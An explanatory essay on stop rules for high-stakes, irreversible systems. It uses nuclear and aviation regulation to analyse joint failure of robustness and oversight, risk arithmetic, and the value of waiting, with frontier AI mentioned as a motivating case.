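# When failures of oversight and robustness together should stop a high-stakes, irreversible system

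## What a stop rule contains and what counts as joint failure

Nuclear plants and airlines have rules, written in advance, for when they must stop operating. Some of these rules concern equipment. Westinghouse reactors, a common American design, typically have three auxiliary feedwater trains, which are separate sets of pumps and pipes that keep water flowing to the steam generators when the normal supply fails. If one train breaks down, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s model operating limits for these plants give the operator 72 hours to repair it while the reactor keeps running. Other rules concern management. Under the *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), the manual NRC staff use to judge how well companies run their plants, the agency can order a reactor shut because managers have repeatedly failed to correct serious faults, whether or not any particular pump is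 broken.

A stop rule sets out in advance what finding requires a system to stop, who decides, and what the operator must show before restarting it. The stop may be a reactor shutdown, the grounding of an aircraft type, a ban on an airline or the withdrawal of an AI model. Such rules matter most for systems that can do irreversible harm. These systems have two protections against that harm. Robustness is the system's own ability to withstand faults, and oversight comes from the people and institutions that watch it and can intervene. Joint failure occurs when both fall below the required level, so that neither makes up for the other.

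"Joint failure" is an analyst's description drawn from rules that weigh evidence about both oversight and robustness. No regulator has a rule by that name. The term has become more useful as governments and companies write stop rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because they can learn what to copy or avoid from decades of practice in nuclear power and aviation.

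### Robustness, oversight and irreversible harm

Robustness is a system's ability to withstand faults, errors and attacks without serious harm, and to recover; some writers call it resilience. A twin-engine airliner that can reach an airport on one engine is robust against the loss of the other, and a reactor with two emergency diesel generators is robust against the loss of one. The protection that remains after a fault is what matters, and the NRC sets its repair times accordingly. The operator has 72 hours to restore a single generator that is out of service, but if both are out, it has only 2 hours to restore one. If only one is out, the operator must also, typically within 24 hours, either confirm that the same cause has not disabled the second generator or start the second to test it.

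Oversight means the people, rules and institutions that detect problems and can compel correction. At an American reactor, these include the NRC's resident inspectors and the operator's own programme for finding and fixing faults. In aviation, they include the national authority that certifies an airline and ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, which audits the national authorities. Because some oversight takes place inside the operator, it can be confused with robustness. A failed pump is a weakness in robustness, but it is a weakness in oversight if the operator's maintenance department keeps overlooking failed pumps.

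Oversight is harder to measure than pressure or temperature, but the NRC uses a crude count rather than relying on impressions. When inspectors record at least 12 findings in a year about how a plant identifies and resolves its problems, the agency treats them as a "theme". A theme that appears in three consecutive assessment letters becomes a formal issue.

Irreversible harm is harm that nobody can realistically undo. The standard nuclear example is an uncontrolled release of radioactivity that leaves land uninhabitable for generations, and the standard aviation example is the deaths in an airliner crash.

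### Four combinations and the usual response to each

If each protection is either adequate or weak, there are four possible states.

| Robustness | Oversight | Usual response | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Adequate | Normal operation | A reactor under routine inspection only |
| Weak | Adequate | Repair within a time limit | One feedwater train out of service, 72 hours to fix it |
| Adequate | Weak | Closer supervision | Regulator's follow-up when a plant keeps missing its own problems |
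| Weak | Weak | Halt | Shutdown of a reactor with serious faults that managers have not corrected |

The table describes ordinary cases, but either weakness alone can be serious enough to force a halt. When a reactor loses two of its three feedwater trains, the NRC generally allows no time for repairs and requires the operator to take it out of power operation within 6 hours, however good the management. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* (2005) allows a ban on every airline that a country certifies, based partly on evidence that the country's authority cannot enforce safety standards.

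Weak oversight also does not imply that a particular machine is unsafe. ICAO publishes a "significant safety concern" when an audit finds a serious lapse by a state. The Flight Safety Foundation noted that such a finding means the state is not doing enough to ensure that international standards take effect, and does not necessarily indicate a deficiency at any particular airline or airport. An airline in that state may be excellent, but its passengers have less reason to be sure that it is.

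### Three ways to combine the findings

A regulator that has assessed a system's robustness and its oversight still has to decide how to combine the two findings. It may halt the system if either is weak, halt it only if both are weak, or let strength in one offset weakness in the other and halt only when the combined score is too low.

The choice of rule changes which operators have to stop. As an example of this general pattern, with invented scores, suppose a regulator scores operators out of ten on each protection, sets a minimum of five for each, and under the compensating rule requires a total of at least twelve.

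| Operator | Robustness | Oversight | Either weakness suffices | Both needed | Strength can compensate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 9 | Halt | Continue | Continue |
| B | 5 | 6 | Continue | Continue | Halt |
| C | 4 | 4 | Halt | Halt | Halt |

Operator C is in joint failure, and all three rules stop it, provided the total required is at least the sum of the two minimums. A regulator can therefore conclude that C must stop without first deciding which rule is right. The rules disagree about A and B. Operator B passes both minimums, but by so little that the compensating rule stops it.

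Each rule also has a flaw. The "either" rule stops operators whose strength in one area might well have contained the problem in the other. The "both" rule, used alone, would let a reactor with no working pumps keep running if its managers were superb, which nobody would accept. Compensation has a milder version of the same flaw, because enough credit for good management can offset almost any state of the equipment unless the rule also sets a minimum standard.

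Real rules mix the three. The European airline ban is written as an "either" rule. The European Commission's *On the application of Regulation (EC) N° 2111/2005* (2010) confirmed that any one criterion may justify a ban "on its own, or in combination with others". The wording of ICAO's significant safety concern comes closer to "both". According to ICAO, the concern arises when a state lets a holder keep using an authorisation without meeting minimum requirements, and this results in an immediate safety risk. The example is imperfect because the finding is a judgment on the state and does not by itself ground anyone.

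Compensation is clearest in the nuclear rules. Model wording that the NRC circulated in 1980 allowed equipment that had lost its emergency power supply to still count as working if its normal supply was available and its redundant partners were sound. A technical strength could therefore offset a technical weakness. The current model limits go further and allow more time for weak equipment if risk management is good. A plant with an approved programme for calculating risk may replace the fixed 72 hours for a feedwater train with a calculated period of up to 30 days. The NRC must accept the operator's methods, and the calculation must reflect the actual plant. After an unexpected change in the plant's condition, the operator has at most 12 hours to recalculate the period.

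The model limits restrict this credit by allowing no calculated extension when both diesel generators are out, or when two feedwater trains are out for unrelated reasons. The regulator therefore lets strong management offset weak equipment only up to a point, after which only the condition of the equipment counts. This seems a sensible way to combine the rules, since it allows compensation only while there is something left to compensate with.

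Any rule that adds findings together also needs those findings to be distinct. One broken component can show up twice, in an inspector's report and in the plant's performance statistics. The NRC tells its staff not to count both when they have the same underlying cause. The equivalent mistake in judging joint failure would be to treat one failed pump as proof of both weak robustness and weak oversight, with no further evidence about how anyone handled it.

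### The five parts of a stop rule

A usable stop rule has five parts, whichever failures it combines. The US rule on reactor safety limits, in *Technical specifications* in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), contains all five in a few sentences.

- **Trigger:** the measurement, finding or event that brings the rule into force. Here it is a reading such as the pressure of the reactor's cooling water, chosen because it bears on the barriers that hold radioactivity in.
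- **Threshold:** the level at which the trigger counts. The plant's licence contains the figure.
- **Decision-maker:** whoever has the authority to stop the system, and to let it start again. The operator must shut the reactor and has no discretion in the matter; the Commission decides on restart.
- **Action:** what has to happen. The reactor shuts down.
- **Restart condition:** what the operator must show, and to whom. It has to notify the Commission, establish the cause, record the basis for its corrective action, and wait for permission.

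A rule about trust in the operator has the same five parts, but judgments replace most of the numbers. For example, the threshold for the NRC's shutdown order is a lack of "reasonable assurance" that the operator can or will protect the public.

Switching a system off can be dangerous, so the action in a stop rule has to aim for a safe state, a condition in which people can leave the stopped system alone without it causing harm. If all three feedwater trains at a nuclear plant fail, for example, the NRC suspends its own shutdown requirements until the operator has one train working, because the plant needs that water to cool down.

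In legal scholarship, *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) divides the subject a little differently, separating the technical means of stopping, the authority to stop, the evidence that justifies it, and the question of whose knowledge counts. The last is a useful addition to the question of who decides. Anyone can see that a person has fallen on an escalator, so anyone may press the red button, but hardly anyone outside a control room could tell that a reactor is near a limit. Perez also treats the conditions for reopening as something the law has to settle. These are easy to leave out. Of the forty AI governance instruments surveyed, only seven contained binding requirements to stop, and none gave a complete account of when operation may resume.

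### Halting a system and refusing to authorise it

A regulator can keep a dangerous system from operating by halting it once it is running or by refusing it permission to start. The physical result may be identical, but the two differ in who has to prove what. The European Union includes both in its definition of an operating ban, which is the "refusal, suspension, revocation or restriction" of an airline's permission for safety reasons.

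Before a system is authorised, the applicant has to make the case for it. A company that wants to run an American reactor must propose the technical limits itself and summarise the reasons for them, so missing evidence counts against it. Once the system is running, the burden usually moves to the regulator. The European criteria for banning an airline over its own condition require verified evidence of serious deficiencies, and the airline has a right to a hearing. Missing evidence then works in the operator's favour, which the European Commission acknowledged when it named dependence on "available and verifiable information" as one of the ban list's two limitations.

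After a halt, the burden of proof returns to the airline, which stays banned until it can demonstrate that it has corrected its deficiencies in a lasting way. A restart therefore looks much like a first application. The power to reject an application and the power to impose a ban also overlap in another way, because European officials may count a rejected application as evidence for a ban.

Technical limits in a licence partly avoid this problem. The operator accepts the threshold while it still carries the burden of proof, so if the reactor later crosses that threshold, nobody has to prove that it is dangerous before it stops. The NRC's shutdown order for an untrustworthy operator is an intermediate case. The agency has to justify the order, but it only has to show that it lacks assurance, which is much easier than showing that an accident is coming. If a system needs no permission to start,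 its operator never carries the burden of proof, and a regulator that wants to halt it has to build the whole case while the system runs.

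## Why two failures together change the decision

When oversight and robustness both fail, the system should usually be stopped, even if neither failure alone would be reason enough. Each protection exists partly to cover for the other, so when both are weak, the risk is much greater than the sum of the risks from each weakness alone.

### Multiplying the chances

Three things have to happen before a system does serious harm. Something has to challenge it, such as a power cut at a reactor. Its robustness has to fail, and then the people overseeing it have to fail to step in, whether by ordering a repair months earlier or by stopping the plant on the day. As a rough model:

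yearly rate of serious harm = dangerous challenges per year × chance that robustness fails × chance that oversight fails to intervene

In an invented example, a plant faces a dangerous challenge once every ten years (0.1 a year), its robustness fails in 1 challenge out of 100, and oversight misses 1 in 20 of those failures. The rate of serious accidents is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00005 a year, or one every 20,000 years. The table shows how this rate changes when each protection gets worse alone, and then when both do.

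| State of the plant | Chance robustness fails | Chance oversight fails | Serious accidents per year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both adequate | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00005 (1 in 20,000) | – |
| Weak robustness | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.001 (1 in 1,000) | 20 times |
| Weak oversight | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0005 (1 in 2,000) | 10 times |
| Both weak | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.01 (1 in 100) | 200 times |

When both weaknesses are present, accidents happen nearly seven times as often as an analyst would predict by studying each weakness separately and adding up the extra risk. That analyst would expect an accident about every 700 years.

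By the same arithmetic, restoring good oversight prevents 0.009 accidents a year at the plant with weak equipment, 20 times the 0.00045 it prevents at the plant with sound equipment. That is a reason to send scarce inspectors to the plants in the worst repair. It also explains why a regulator can tolerate a broken pump for three days at a well-run plant but should be much less tolerant of the same fault at a poorly run one.

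### When one cause disables both protections

Multiplying the chances in this way is correct only if the two protections fail independently, and often they don't. A single cause can disable several protections at once, even when engineers have deliberately tried to keep them separate. This is called a common-cause failure. Many nuclear plants drive some auxiliary feedwater pumps with electric motors and others with steam turbines, so that a power cut cannot stop them all. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for the agency's risk analysts, describes a 1998 case at the Sequoyah plant in which the packing failed on pumps of both kinds. The pumps had similar parts despite their different drives.

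The simplest way to put a number on this is the beta-factor model, which splits a component's total chance of failure, Q, into an independent part and a shared part:

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

Beta (β) is the fraction of failures that come from a shared cause, and the model assumes every such failure disables the whole group. The NRC now uses a more detailed method that separately estimates how often two, three or more components fail together. Its handbook still describes the beta factor as useful when data are scarce.

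Suppose that 10% of robustness failures also disable oversight. In those cases oversight is certain to fail, and in the other 90% it fails 1 time in 20 as before. The first row of the table becomes:

0.1 × 0.01 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.000145

The rate has nearly tripled, and more than two thirds of it now comes from the shared cause. Better inspectors would not help much, because even if ordinary oversight never failed, the rate would still be 0.0001. Where both protections are already weak, the same link raises the rate only from 0.01 to 0.011. Shared causes therefore distort the estimates most for plants that look safe.

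Extending the model from pumps to inspectors is an analogy. The NRC mostly applies common-cause models to redundant parts within one system, because that is how it collects the data. There is no comparable record for a plant and its overseers. The 10% is a guess, used to show how much a small link between the two failures can matter.

A power company that needs to cut costs may weaken both robustness and oversight in the same budget by postponing the replacement of old valves and shrinking the team that audits maintenance. Concealment links the two failures more directly, because managers who hide a crack from the regulator leave it in place and remove the regulator's reason to look for it. The NRC has found that, within a plant, a large part of the risk from a poor practice often comes from the increased potential for common-cause failure, since one bad maintenance habit can affect every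 redundant pump.

Cost pressure can also weaken both protections at the same operator, even when no single event disables both. Suppose nine operators in ten match the first row of the table, and the tenth, which is short of money, matches the last. An analyst who knew only the industry averages would multiply them and get about 0.00028 accidents a year per plant. The true average is about 0.001, nearly four times as high. Because the tenth operator accounts for 96% of that average, stopping it would prevent more accidents than any improvement at the other nine.

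Reactor designers have long relied on defence in depth, meaning several independent barriers against an accident. In 2017, the International Nuclear Safety Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), applied similar thinking to institutions in the IAEA report *Ensuring Robust National Nuclear Safety Systems* (INSAG-27). The report proposed "institutional strength in depth", with three independent parts: the industry, the regulator, and stakeholders such as workers, the public and parliament. If the industry fails in its duty, the regulator can stop it from operating. If both fail, stakeholders can apply political pressure. The industry part has four layers, ranging from the operator's internal reviewers to international inspections by other operators and the IAEA.

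The group wrote, with the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in mind, that no common failure should be able to affect every part. Japan had an advanced nuclear industry, an experienced regulator and a visit from international reviewers in 2007. But people widely assumed that its plants were safe, which discouraged them from challenging the level of safety. A shared belief can be a common cause of failure, as a budget cut can, and is harder to spot because nobody has to do anything wrong.

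The stakeholder layer seems to me the weakest of the three as a protection against an imminent accident, since

 political pressure can take months or years to work. It is better suited to repairing a weak regulator than to stopping a particular reactor. INSAG-27 also stops short of a stop rule. It recommends guidelines and reviews for institutions, but sets no level of institutional weakness at which a plant must shut down.

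### What a clean inspection is worth

Weak oversight does further damage because most evidence about robustness comes from oversight. People can't directly observe how often a plant's robustness fails, so they infer it from tests and inspections. A careless inspector may write the same clean report about a plant where it fails 1 time in 100 and one where it fails 1 time in 5.

If 20 of 100 plants have a serious defect, inspectors who catch 95% of defects and raise no false alarms will find 19 of the 20. That leaves 81 plants with clean reports, one of which is defective, so a clean report reduces the chance of a serious defect from 20% to about 1%. If the inspectors catch only half the defects, 90 plants get clean reports and 10 of those are defective, so a clean report reduces the chance only to about 11%.

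This uncertainty also affects the accident rate. Suppose a defective plant has the weak robustness in the table (0.2) and a sound one has adequate robustness (0.01). The average chance that robustness fails is about 0.012 after a clean report from the good inspectors and about 0.031 after one from the poor inspectors. If the poor inspectors also belong to a system that fails to intervene half the time, rather than 1 time in 20, the accident rate is about 25 times higher, even though both plants have passed inspection. The more frequent failure to intervene accounts for a factor of 10, and the greater uncertainty about the plant's state accounts for the remaining factor of 2.5.

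A second clean report helps only if the second team would catch what the first one missed. If it were fully independent and also caught half of all defects, the chance of a defect would fall from 11% to about 6%. If it relied on the same checklist and the same falsified records, the chance would stay at 11%.

Inspectors who catch half of all defects miss, on average, one for every one they report. A serious defect found at a poorly overseen plant should therefore cause more alarm than the same defect found at a well-overseen one, because the poorly overseen plant probably has others that inspectors missed.

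In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) draw on their experience with critical systems such as flight controls to recommend a similar test for evidence. They ask how much a result adds to what people already believed and whether it would also fit the opposite conclusion. They also warn against assuming that a backup will fail independently of the main system because it was developed separately. They argue that random testing and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures, give very low confidence on their own for AI models, whose inner workings remain poorly understood.

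### Weighing the risk against the cost of halting

A high accident rate does not by itself settle whether to halt, since halting has costs too. The simplest rule is to halt when the expected loss from continuing is greater than the cost of stopping:

yearly rate of serious harm × loss if it happens > yearly cost of halting

Strictly, the rate should include only the risk that a halt would remove, because a reactor that has shut down still contains hot fuel.

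Suppose an accident would cost $100 billion and a year's halt would cost $500 million. Dividing the cost of the halt by the cost of the accident gives a threshold of 0.005 accidents a year. In the table, only the plant with both weaknesses exceeds it. If the accident would cost $2 trillion, the threshold falls to 0.00025, and either weakness alone justifies a halt. The case for an "either" rule over a "both" rule therefore grows stronger as the possible harm increases relative to the cost of stopping.

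Halting a system can cause harm as well as lose revenue. The strongest form of the precautionary principle calls for regulating an activity even when nobody can show it is likely to cause significant harm. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2003) objected that this form "leads in no direction at all", because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. For example, if a country closes a reactor and burns more coal instead, the extra air pollution will kill people.

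This can reverse the result even in a case of joint failure. At 0.01 accidents a year and $100 billion an accident, the expected loss from continuing is $1 billion a year. If the replacement coal did $600 million of damage to health, the full cost of halting would be $1.1 billion, and the reactor should keep running while its owner fixed it, or until cleaner power became available. Sunstein accepts that spending money to prevent a small chance of disaster can make sense, much as buying insurance does. He objects to treating precaution as a universal rule, and that objection has much less force against a threshold that counts the risks of both continuing and halting.

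But those risks are not always comparable. For example, the Center for Progressive Reform, an American advocacy group, thought some offshore oil drilling could be avoided by saving energy, with no appreciable risk. Whether such a low-risk alternative exists depends on the case. Airlines can sometimes replace one grounded aircraft type with another, but a hospital cannot replace its only source of power. A halt can also affect people who did nothing wrong. The 2010 moratorium on deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico idled rigs unconnected with the spill that prompted it.

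A harder problem is that the accident rate may be unknown. If each of the three numbers in the first row of the table could be ten times too high or too low, the true rate could be anywhere from one accident in 20 years to one in 20 million years. Frontier AI has no established failure rates to start from.

A regulator that cannot estimate the rate can still calculate the threshold that would justify a halt, and then check whether the evidence shows that the real rate is lower. Confidence in the answer matters as much as the answer itself. Suppose a safety analysis puts the rate at 0.00005, but there is a 5% chance that the analysis is badly wrong and the rate is really 0.01. The weighted average is about 0.00055, 11 times the analysis's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of error, which weak oversight increases.

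### The value of waiting when harm is irreversible

A temporary halt allows time to learn more before deciding whether to continue or close for good. This is worth more when the harm is irreversible. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) points out that any loss is irreversible in the sense that time does not run backwards, so the word needs a narrower meaning. It could mean the loss of something unique, or the loss of flexibility, which economists can put a value on. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes preserving flexibility as paying a premium to freeze the present situation while new information comes in.

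The economic result goes back to two 1974 papers, one by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the other by Claude Henry. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, summarise the result as showing that it can be best to delay an all-or-nothing, irreversible choice, even though waiting has a cost, when its future benefits are uncertain and there is a chance to learn about them.

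A dam that would permanently flood a valley is a simple example. Building it now brings a benefit of 10 in the first period. In the second period, there is an 80% chance of a further benefit of 50 and a 20% chance that the valley turns out to have been so valuable that the loss is 100.

- **Build now:** 10 + (0.8 × 50) − (0.2 × 100) = 30
- **Wait, find out, and build only if the news is good:** 0.8 × 50 = 40

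Waiting is better than building now, even though building now has a positive expected result of 30. Waiting is worth 40, but an analyst who ignored the chance to learn would value it at only 20, the expected result of building later without new information. Economists call the difference of 20 the quasi-option value.

Building now can still be the better choice even when it is irreversible. If the first-period benefit were 25 instead of 10, building now would be worth 45 and waiting would still be worth 40. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stressed this point in *Quasi-Option Value* when they defended the original result. In their model, the quasi-option value is never negative, but it can be smaller than the benefit people give up by waiting.

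Running a risky plant differs from building a dam, because the irreversible event is only possible rather than certain. A similar argument still applies. Let B be the benefit of running the plant during an investigation, q the chance of an irreversible accident in that time, L the direct loss from the accident, and W the value of being able to choose what to do afterwards. If investigators learn the same amount either way, halting is worth W, and continuing is worth B + (1 − q)W − qL. Continuing is better only if:

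B > q × (L + W)

Irreversibility adds W to the loss, because an accident destroys the plant and also removes the later choice. With B at $500 million, L at $100 billion and W at $50 billion, the threshold for halting falls from 0.005 to about 0.0033. This change is modest for a single reactor, but W could be larger than everything else in the calculation if the harm would close off most of a society's later choices.

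The argument for waiting depends on learning something during the delay. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, states that delay gains nothing if people cannot resolve their ignorance. The argument therefore doesn't support a halt without an investigation, though such a halt may still meet the simpler threshold.

It also matters where the information comes from. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish learning that can happen while people wait from learning that comes only from going ahead. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field contains oil, which strengthens the case for some drilling. Inspectors can look for cracks in a reactor while it is shut down, and may be able to see more of it then, but some faults appear only in operation. The best way to find those faults may be a limited trial, with the limit depending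 on how much operation it takes to reveal them.

Halting can also cause irreversible losses. Skilled crews may leave, and equipment built for one purpose may have no other use. The OECD describes the same difficulty in climate policy, where acting early commits money that cannot be recovered, while waiting allows irreversible warming. In such cases each choice preserves some flexibility, and the analyst has to compare the value of each.

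Economists also disagree about how far the 1974 result extends. Several later papers found that it could fail when people choose how much of something to do rather than whether to do it. Gollier and Treich concluded that the general link between greater uncertainty and preserving flexibility has a weak economic basis, because other factors, such as the wish to save more when the future looks more uncertain, can have the opposite effect. Narain and colleagues replied that the exceptions are rather special and probably unimportant in practice. A full halt is close to the all-or-nothing choice in the original papers, so the dispute matters more for partial restrictions, such as running a reactor at reduced power.

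There is little evidence on how much waiting is worth in practice. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests which found that the value of waiting justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. In most decisions to halt a system, estimates of accident risk and cost will probably also matter more than the adjustment for irreversibility.

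### Technologies that may be too risky to run at all

An operator or regulator could correct the weaknesses described so far. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that this is not possible in some technologies because of two features. The first is interactive complexity, where small faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw. The second is tight coupling, where one fault leads quickly to the next, leaving little time or slack for anyone to step in. In the formula, complexity limits how far designers can reduce the chance that robustness fails, and tight coupling limits how far anyone can reduce the chance that oversight fails to intervene.

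Perrow concluded that serious accidents in such systems were inevitable, however rare, and that the decision should depend on how catastrophic they could be and what alternatives existed. He would have abandoned nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restricted activities such as genetic engineering, and kept and improved aviation and chemical plants. On this view, setting a restart condition for the worst technologies is a mistake, because no repair or change of management would remove the problem.

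His argument also casts doubt on adding another safeguard after every accident, since each new safeguard can make the system more complicated. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire suppression system, which deals with one hazard but creates another if it fails. They advise engineers to make sure safeguards reduce complexity and tight coupling instead of adding to them.

The main reply to Perrow came from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin. They studied what they called high-reliability organisations, such as US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which ran complex, dangerous operations with remarkably few serious accidents. The researchers attributed this to constant training, overlapping checks and a willingness to let the people closest to a problem act on it. On a carrier's flight deck,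 for example, even the most junior sailor can suspend flight operations. They argued that good organisation could make up for much of the danger that Perrow considered built in.

Their cases show that very reliable operation is possible, but they are weaker evidence of how rare the worst accidents are. If similar plants run for a combined 1,000 years without a serious accident, that record rules out only rates above about 0.003 a year, with 95% confidence. Supporting the 0.00005 in the first row of the table would take about 60,000 accident-free years. A good record therefore may not be enough to test Perrow's claim about rare catastrophes.

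The reply also applies only to operators that have the habits the Berkeley researchers described. An operator that ignores its own inspectors, hides defects or punishes people for stopping work cannot cite aircraft carriers as evidence that its plant is safe. Even someone who rejects Perrow's case for abandoning nuclear power has good reason to stop that operator until it changes.

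## Technical limits that force a reactor or aircraft to stop

The simplest stop rules depend only on the machine's condition. If a pressure is too high, a pump has been out of service for too long or a vessel wall is too thin, the operator has to act, however good its managers are. These limits are tests of robustness. Most of the argument about them happens when engineers and regulators set them, and there is little to dispute once someone has taken the reading.

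### American reactors

Every American power reactor has technical specifications, a set of operating limits attached to its licence. A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.36, requires the company to derive them from the plant's safety analysis, which calculates how the plant would behave in an accident. In an example from an NRC training chapter, the analysis assumes that the pressure of the reactor's cooling water never exceeds 1,325 pounds per square inch, so the specifications set the limit at 1,325. Nobody has shown that the plant would survive a higher pressure, though it might well do so.

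The most serious limits are the safety limits. Violating one forces a shutdown that only the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can end. A plant has very few of them. The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants* (2005), which gives model limits and the reasons for each, lists one for the reactor core and one for coolant pressure.

A plant should never cross a safety limit, because the rule also requires automatic devices that correct the problem first. These devices must be set to act early enough to keep the plant from reaching the limit. If the operator finds that a device does not work as required, the eCFR text requires "appropriate action", which may include a shutdown.

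Limiting conditions for operation govern the equipment. The rule defines them as "the lowest functional capability or performance levels of equipment required for safe operation". When a reactor does not meet one, the operator must either shut it down or follow the remedy in the specifications until it does. The rule requires a limiting condition for anything that fits at least one of these descriptions:

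- instruments that warn the control room of serious deterioration in the boundary that contains the cooling water
- a starting assumption of the accident analysis, such as a maximum temperature
- equipment that the analysis relies on to control an accident
- equipment that experience or risk calculations have shown to be important to public safety

The last item matters because it covers equipment whose importance the original analysis missed.

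Breaking a limiting condition has much milder consequences than crossing a safety limit. The operator repairs the equipment and carries on, usually without asking anyone's permission. The difference makes sense because a broken backup pump reduces the plant's margin, while crossing a safety limit takes the plant outside the range its designers analysed.

The model specifications generally require every redundant part of a safety system to be in working order, even though the plant needs fewer on an ordinary day. The NRC wrote them this way to preserve the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety system to still do its job if any one component fails. If one of two pumps is already broken, the next failure could leave the plant with none. The NRC accepts that risk for the short time allowed for repairs.

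In a hypothetical example under the model limits for Westinghouse reactors, a routine test at noon on Monday shows that one of the three auxiliary feedwater pumps delivers too little water. The operator declares that pump's train inoperable and has 72 hours to restore it. If mechanics repair the pump and it passes its test by noon on Thursday, the reactor keeps running throughout. Otherwise, the operator has until 6 p.m. that day to take the reactor out of power operation, and must then keep cooling the plant until the requirement for that pump no longer applies. If a second pump fails on Tuesday, the operator loses the rest of the 72 hours and must take the reactor out of power operation within six hours.

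No inspector has to be on site for any of this. The operator's own staff carry out the test, declare the failure and start the countdown, so the rule works only if they do so honestly.

The specifications also contain administrative controls, which cover management, procedures, record-keeping and audits. The federal rule does not require an automatic shutdown when a company violates these. A company whose audits are worthless may be breaking its licence, but the technical limits will not force the reactor to stop until the neglect affects a pump or a pressure reading.

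### The Swiss shutdown criteria

Switzerland's technical stop rules, which are part of its general law, are the clearest statutory example of a limit on the machine alone. Most Swiss reactors have no maximum operating life and may run for as long as they are safe. Bundesamt für Energie's *Verordnung des UVEK über die Methodik und die Randbedingungen zur Überprüfung* (2007), the Swiss energy office's explanation of its shutdown ordinance, gives this as the reason for defining in advance when a plant must stop.

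Article 43 of the *Nuclear Energy Ordinance* (2004) covers faults that can be repaired. The licence holder must shut down the plant when it meets a shutdown criterion in its technical specifications or operating regulations. The licence holder may raise the plant above 5% of reactor power again only after taking the necessary measures.

Article 44 is for faults that usually need a major upgrade. Under this part of the *Nuclear Energy Ordinance*, the licence holder must take the plant out of service without delay, and upgrade it, if any one of these is true:

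- Accident analysis shows that the plant can no longer be sure of cooling its core, and that the resulting radiation dose would exceed 100 millisieverts (mSv).
- The primary circuit, meaning the reactor vessel and the pipes that carry its cooling water, may no longer hold.
- The containment around the reactor may no longer hold.

This is an "either" rule, and it applies regardless of how well the plant is managed. The stop is provisional because the plant may return to service after the upgrade, once ENSI, the Swiss nuclear regulator, approves the restart.

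The analysis must include accidents without a natural cause that are expected more often than once in a million years. For natural events, it uses an earthquake or flood of a severity expected once in 10,000 years. Article 8 of the *Nuclear Energy Ordinance* adds one unrelated failure at the same time, such as a pump that does not start.

An earthquake expected once in 10,000 years has about a 0.5% chance of happening during 50 years of operation. The dose test does not cover stronger earthquakes, so a plant can satisfy Article 44 without proof that it would survive one. Setting any limit of this kind depends as much on how much risk a country will accept as on engineering.

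Engineers calculate the 100 mSv dose for an imaginary person who lives and works at the most contaminated spot, so it is not a forecast of what the public would receive. This person is outdoors in the worst possible weather when the radioactive cloud passes, then spends a year eating only food from that spot and taking water and fish from the river next to the plant. For comparison, the average person in Switzerland receives about 6 mSv a year from all sources, including radon gas and medical scans, according to the Bundesamt für Energie's *Faktenblatt zu den Teilrevisionen der Kernenergieverordnung* (2018).

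### Limits on ageing

A separate ordinance, SR 732.114.5, turns Article 44 into measurements. DETEC (2008), the Swiss department for environment, transport and energy, set these limits in the original version:

| Part of the plant | Condition that forces a stop |
|---|---|
| Reactor vessel steel | The temperature below which the steel becomes brittle reaches 93°C, measured a quarter of the way through the wall, or the steel absorbs less than 68 joules in an impact test |
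| Primary circuit | A crack goes all the way through a wall |
| Primary circuit and steel containment | A wall is thinner than the calculated minimum for the design pressure |
| Concrete containment shell | Cracks wider than 0.5 mm and flaking affect more than 20% of the surface, or more than 10% where the concrete is prestressed |

Pipes up to 25 mm in diameter are exempt because they matter less and are easy to replace. The rest of the table focuses on parts that are very difficult or impossible for an operator to replace. According to the energy office's explanation, the drafters also wanted criteria that were easy to check.

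The temperature limit guards against an accident in which the emergency system suddenly pumps cold water into a hot, pressurized vessel, which could crack if its steel were brittle. Steel that is tough when hot can become brittle when cold, and years of neutron radiation raise the temperature at which this happens. The Swiss took both the 93°C and the 68 joules from American guidance, where they were requirements for choosing the steel of a new vessel.

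A crack through the wall also forces a stop. Regular inspection should find cracks while they are still shallow. According to the Bundesamt für Energie, a crack that gets all the way through means that the designers made a mistake or that an unknown process is damaging the metal. Repairing that one crack would not be enough, because the same process could be damaging the metal in places nobody has inspected.

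### Switzerland after Fukushima

Ageing is fairly predictable, but design errors may have been present since the plant opened, and no gauge shows them, so the ordinance gives them a separate trigger. An operator must review its plant's design at once if it has reason to suspect such an error or if the regulator orders a review. It must also do so after an event rated level 1 or higher at its own plant, or level 2 or higher at another plant, on INES, the international scale for nuclear events. Level 1 is the lowest level above zero.

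The tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan on 11 March 2011. According to an order from ENSI (2011), the regulator used this ordinance a week later to make every Swiss plant begin checking its design against earthquakes and floods.

The reactors could keep running during the checks. ENSI's *Taking Nuclear Power Plants out of Service* explains that the calculations take a long time and that the law allows a precautionary shutdown only if there is an immediate threat. An accident elsewhere in the world is not enough. This is a weakness in a limit that depends on a calculation, because nobody knows whether the plant has crossed the limit until the operator finishes the work. The rule therefore lets the plant run during the period when waiting for information is most valuable.

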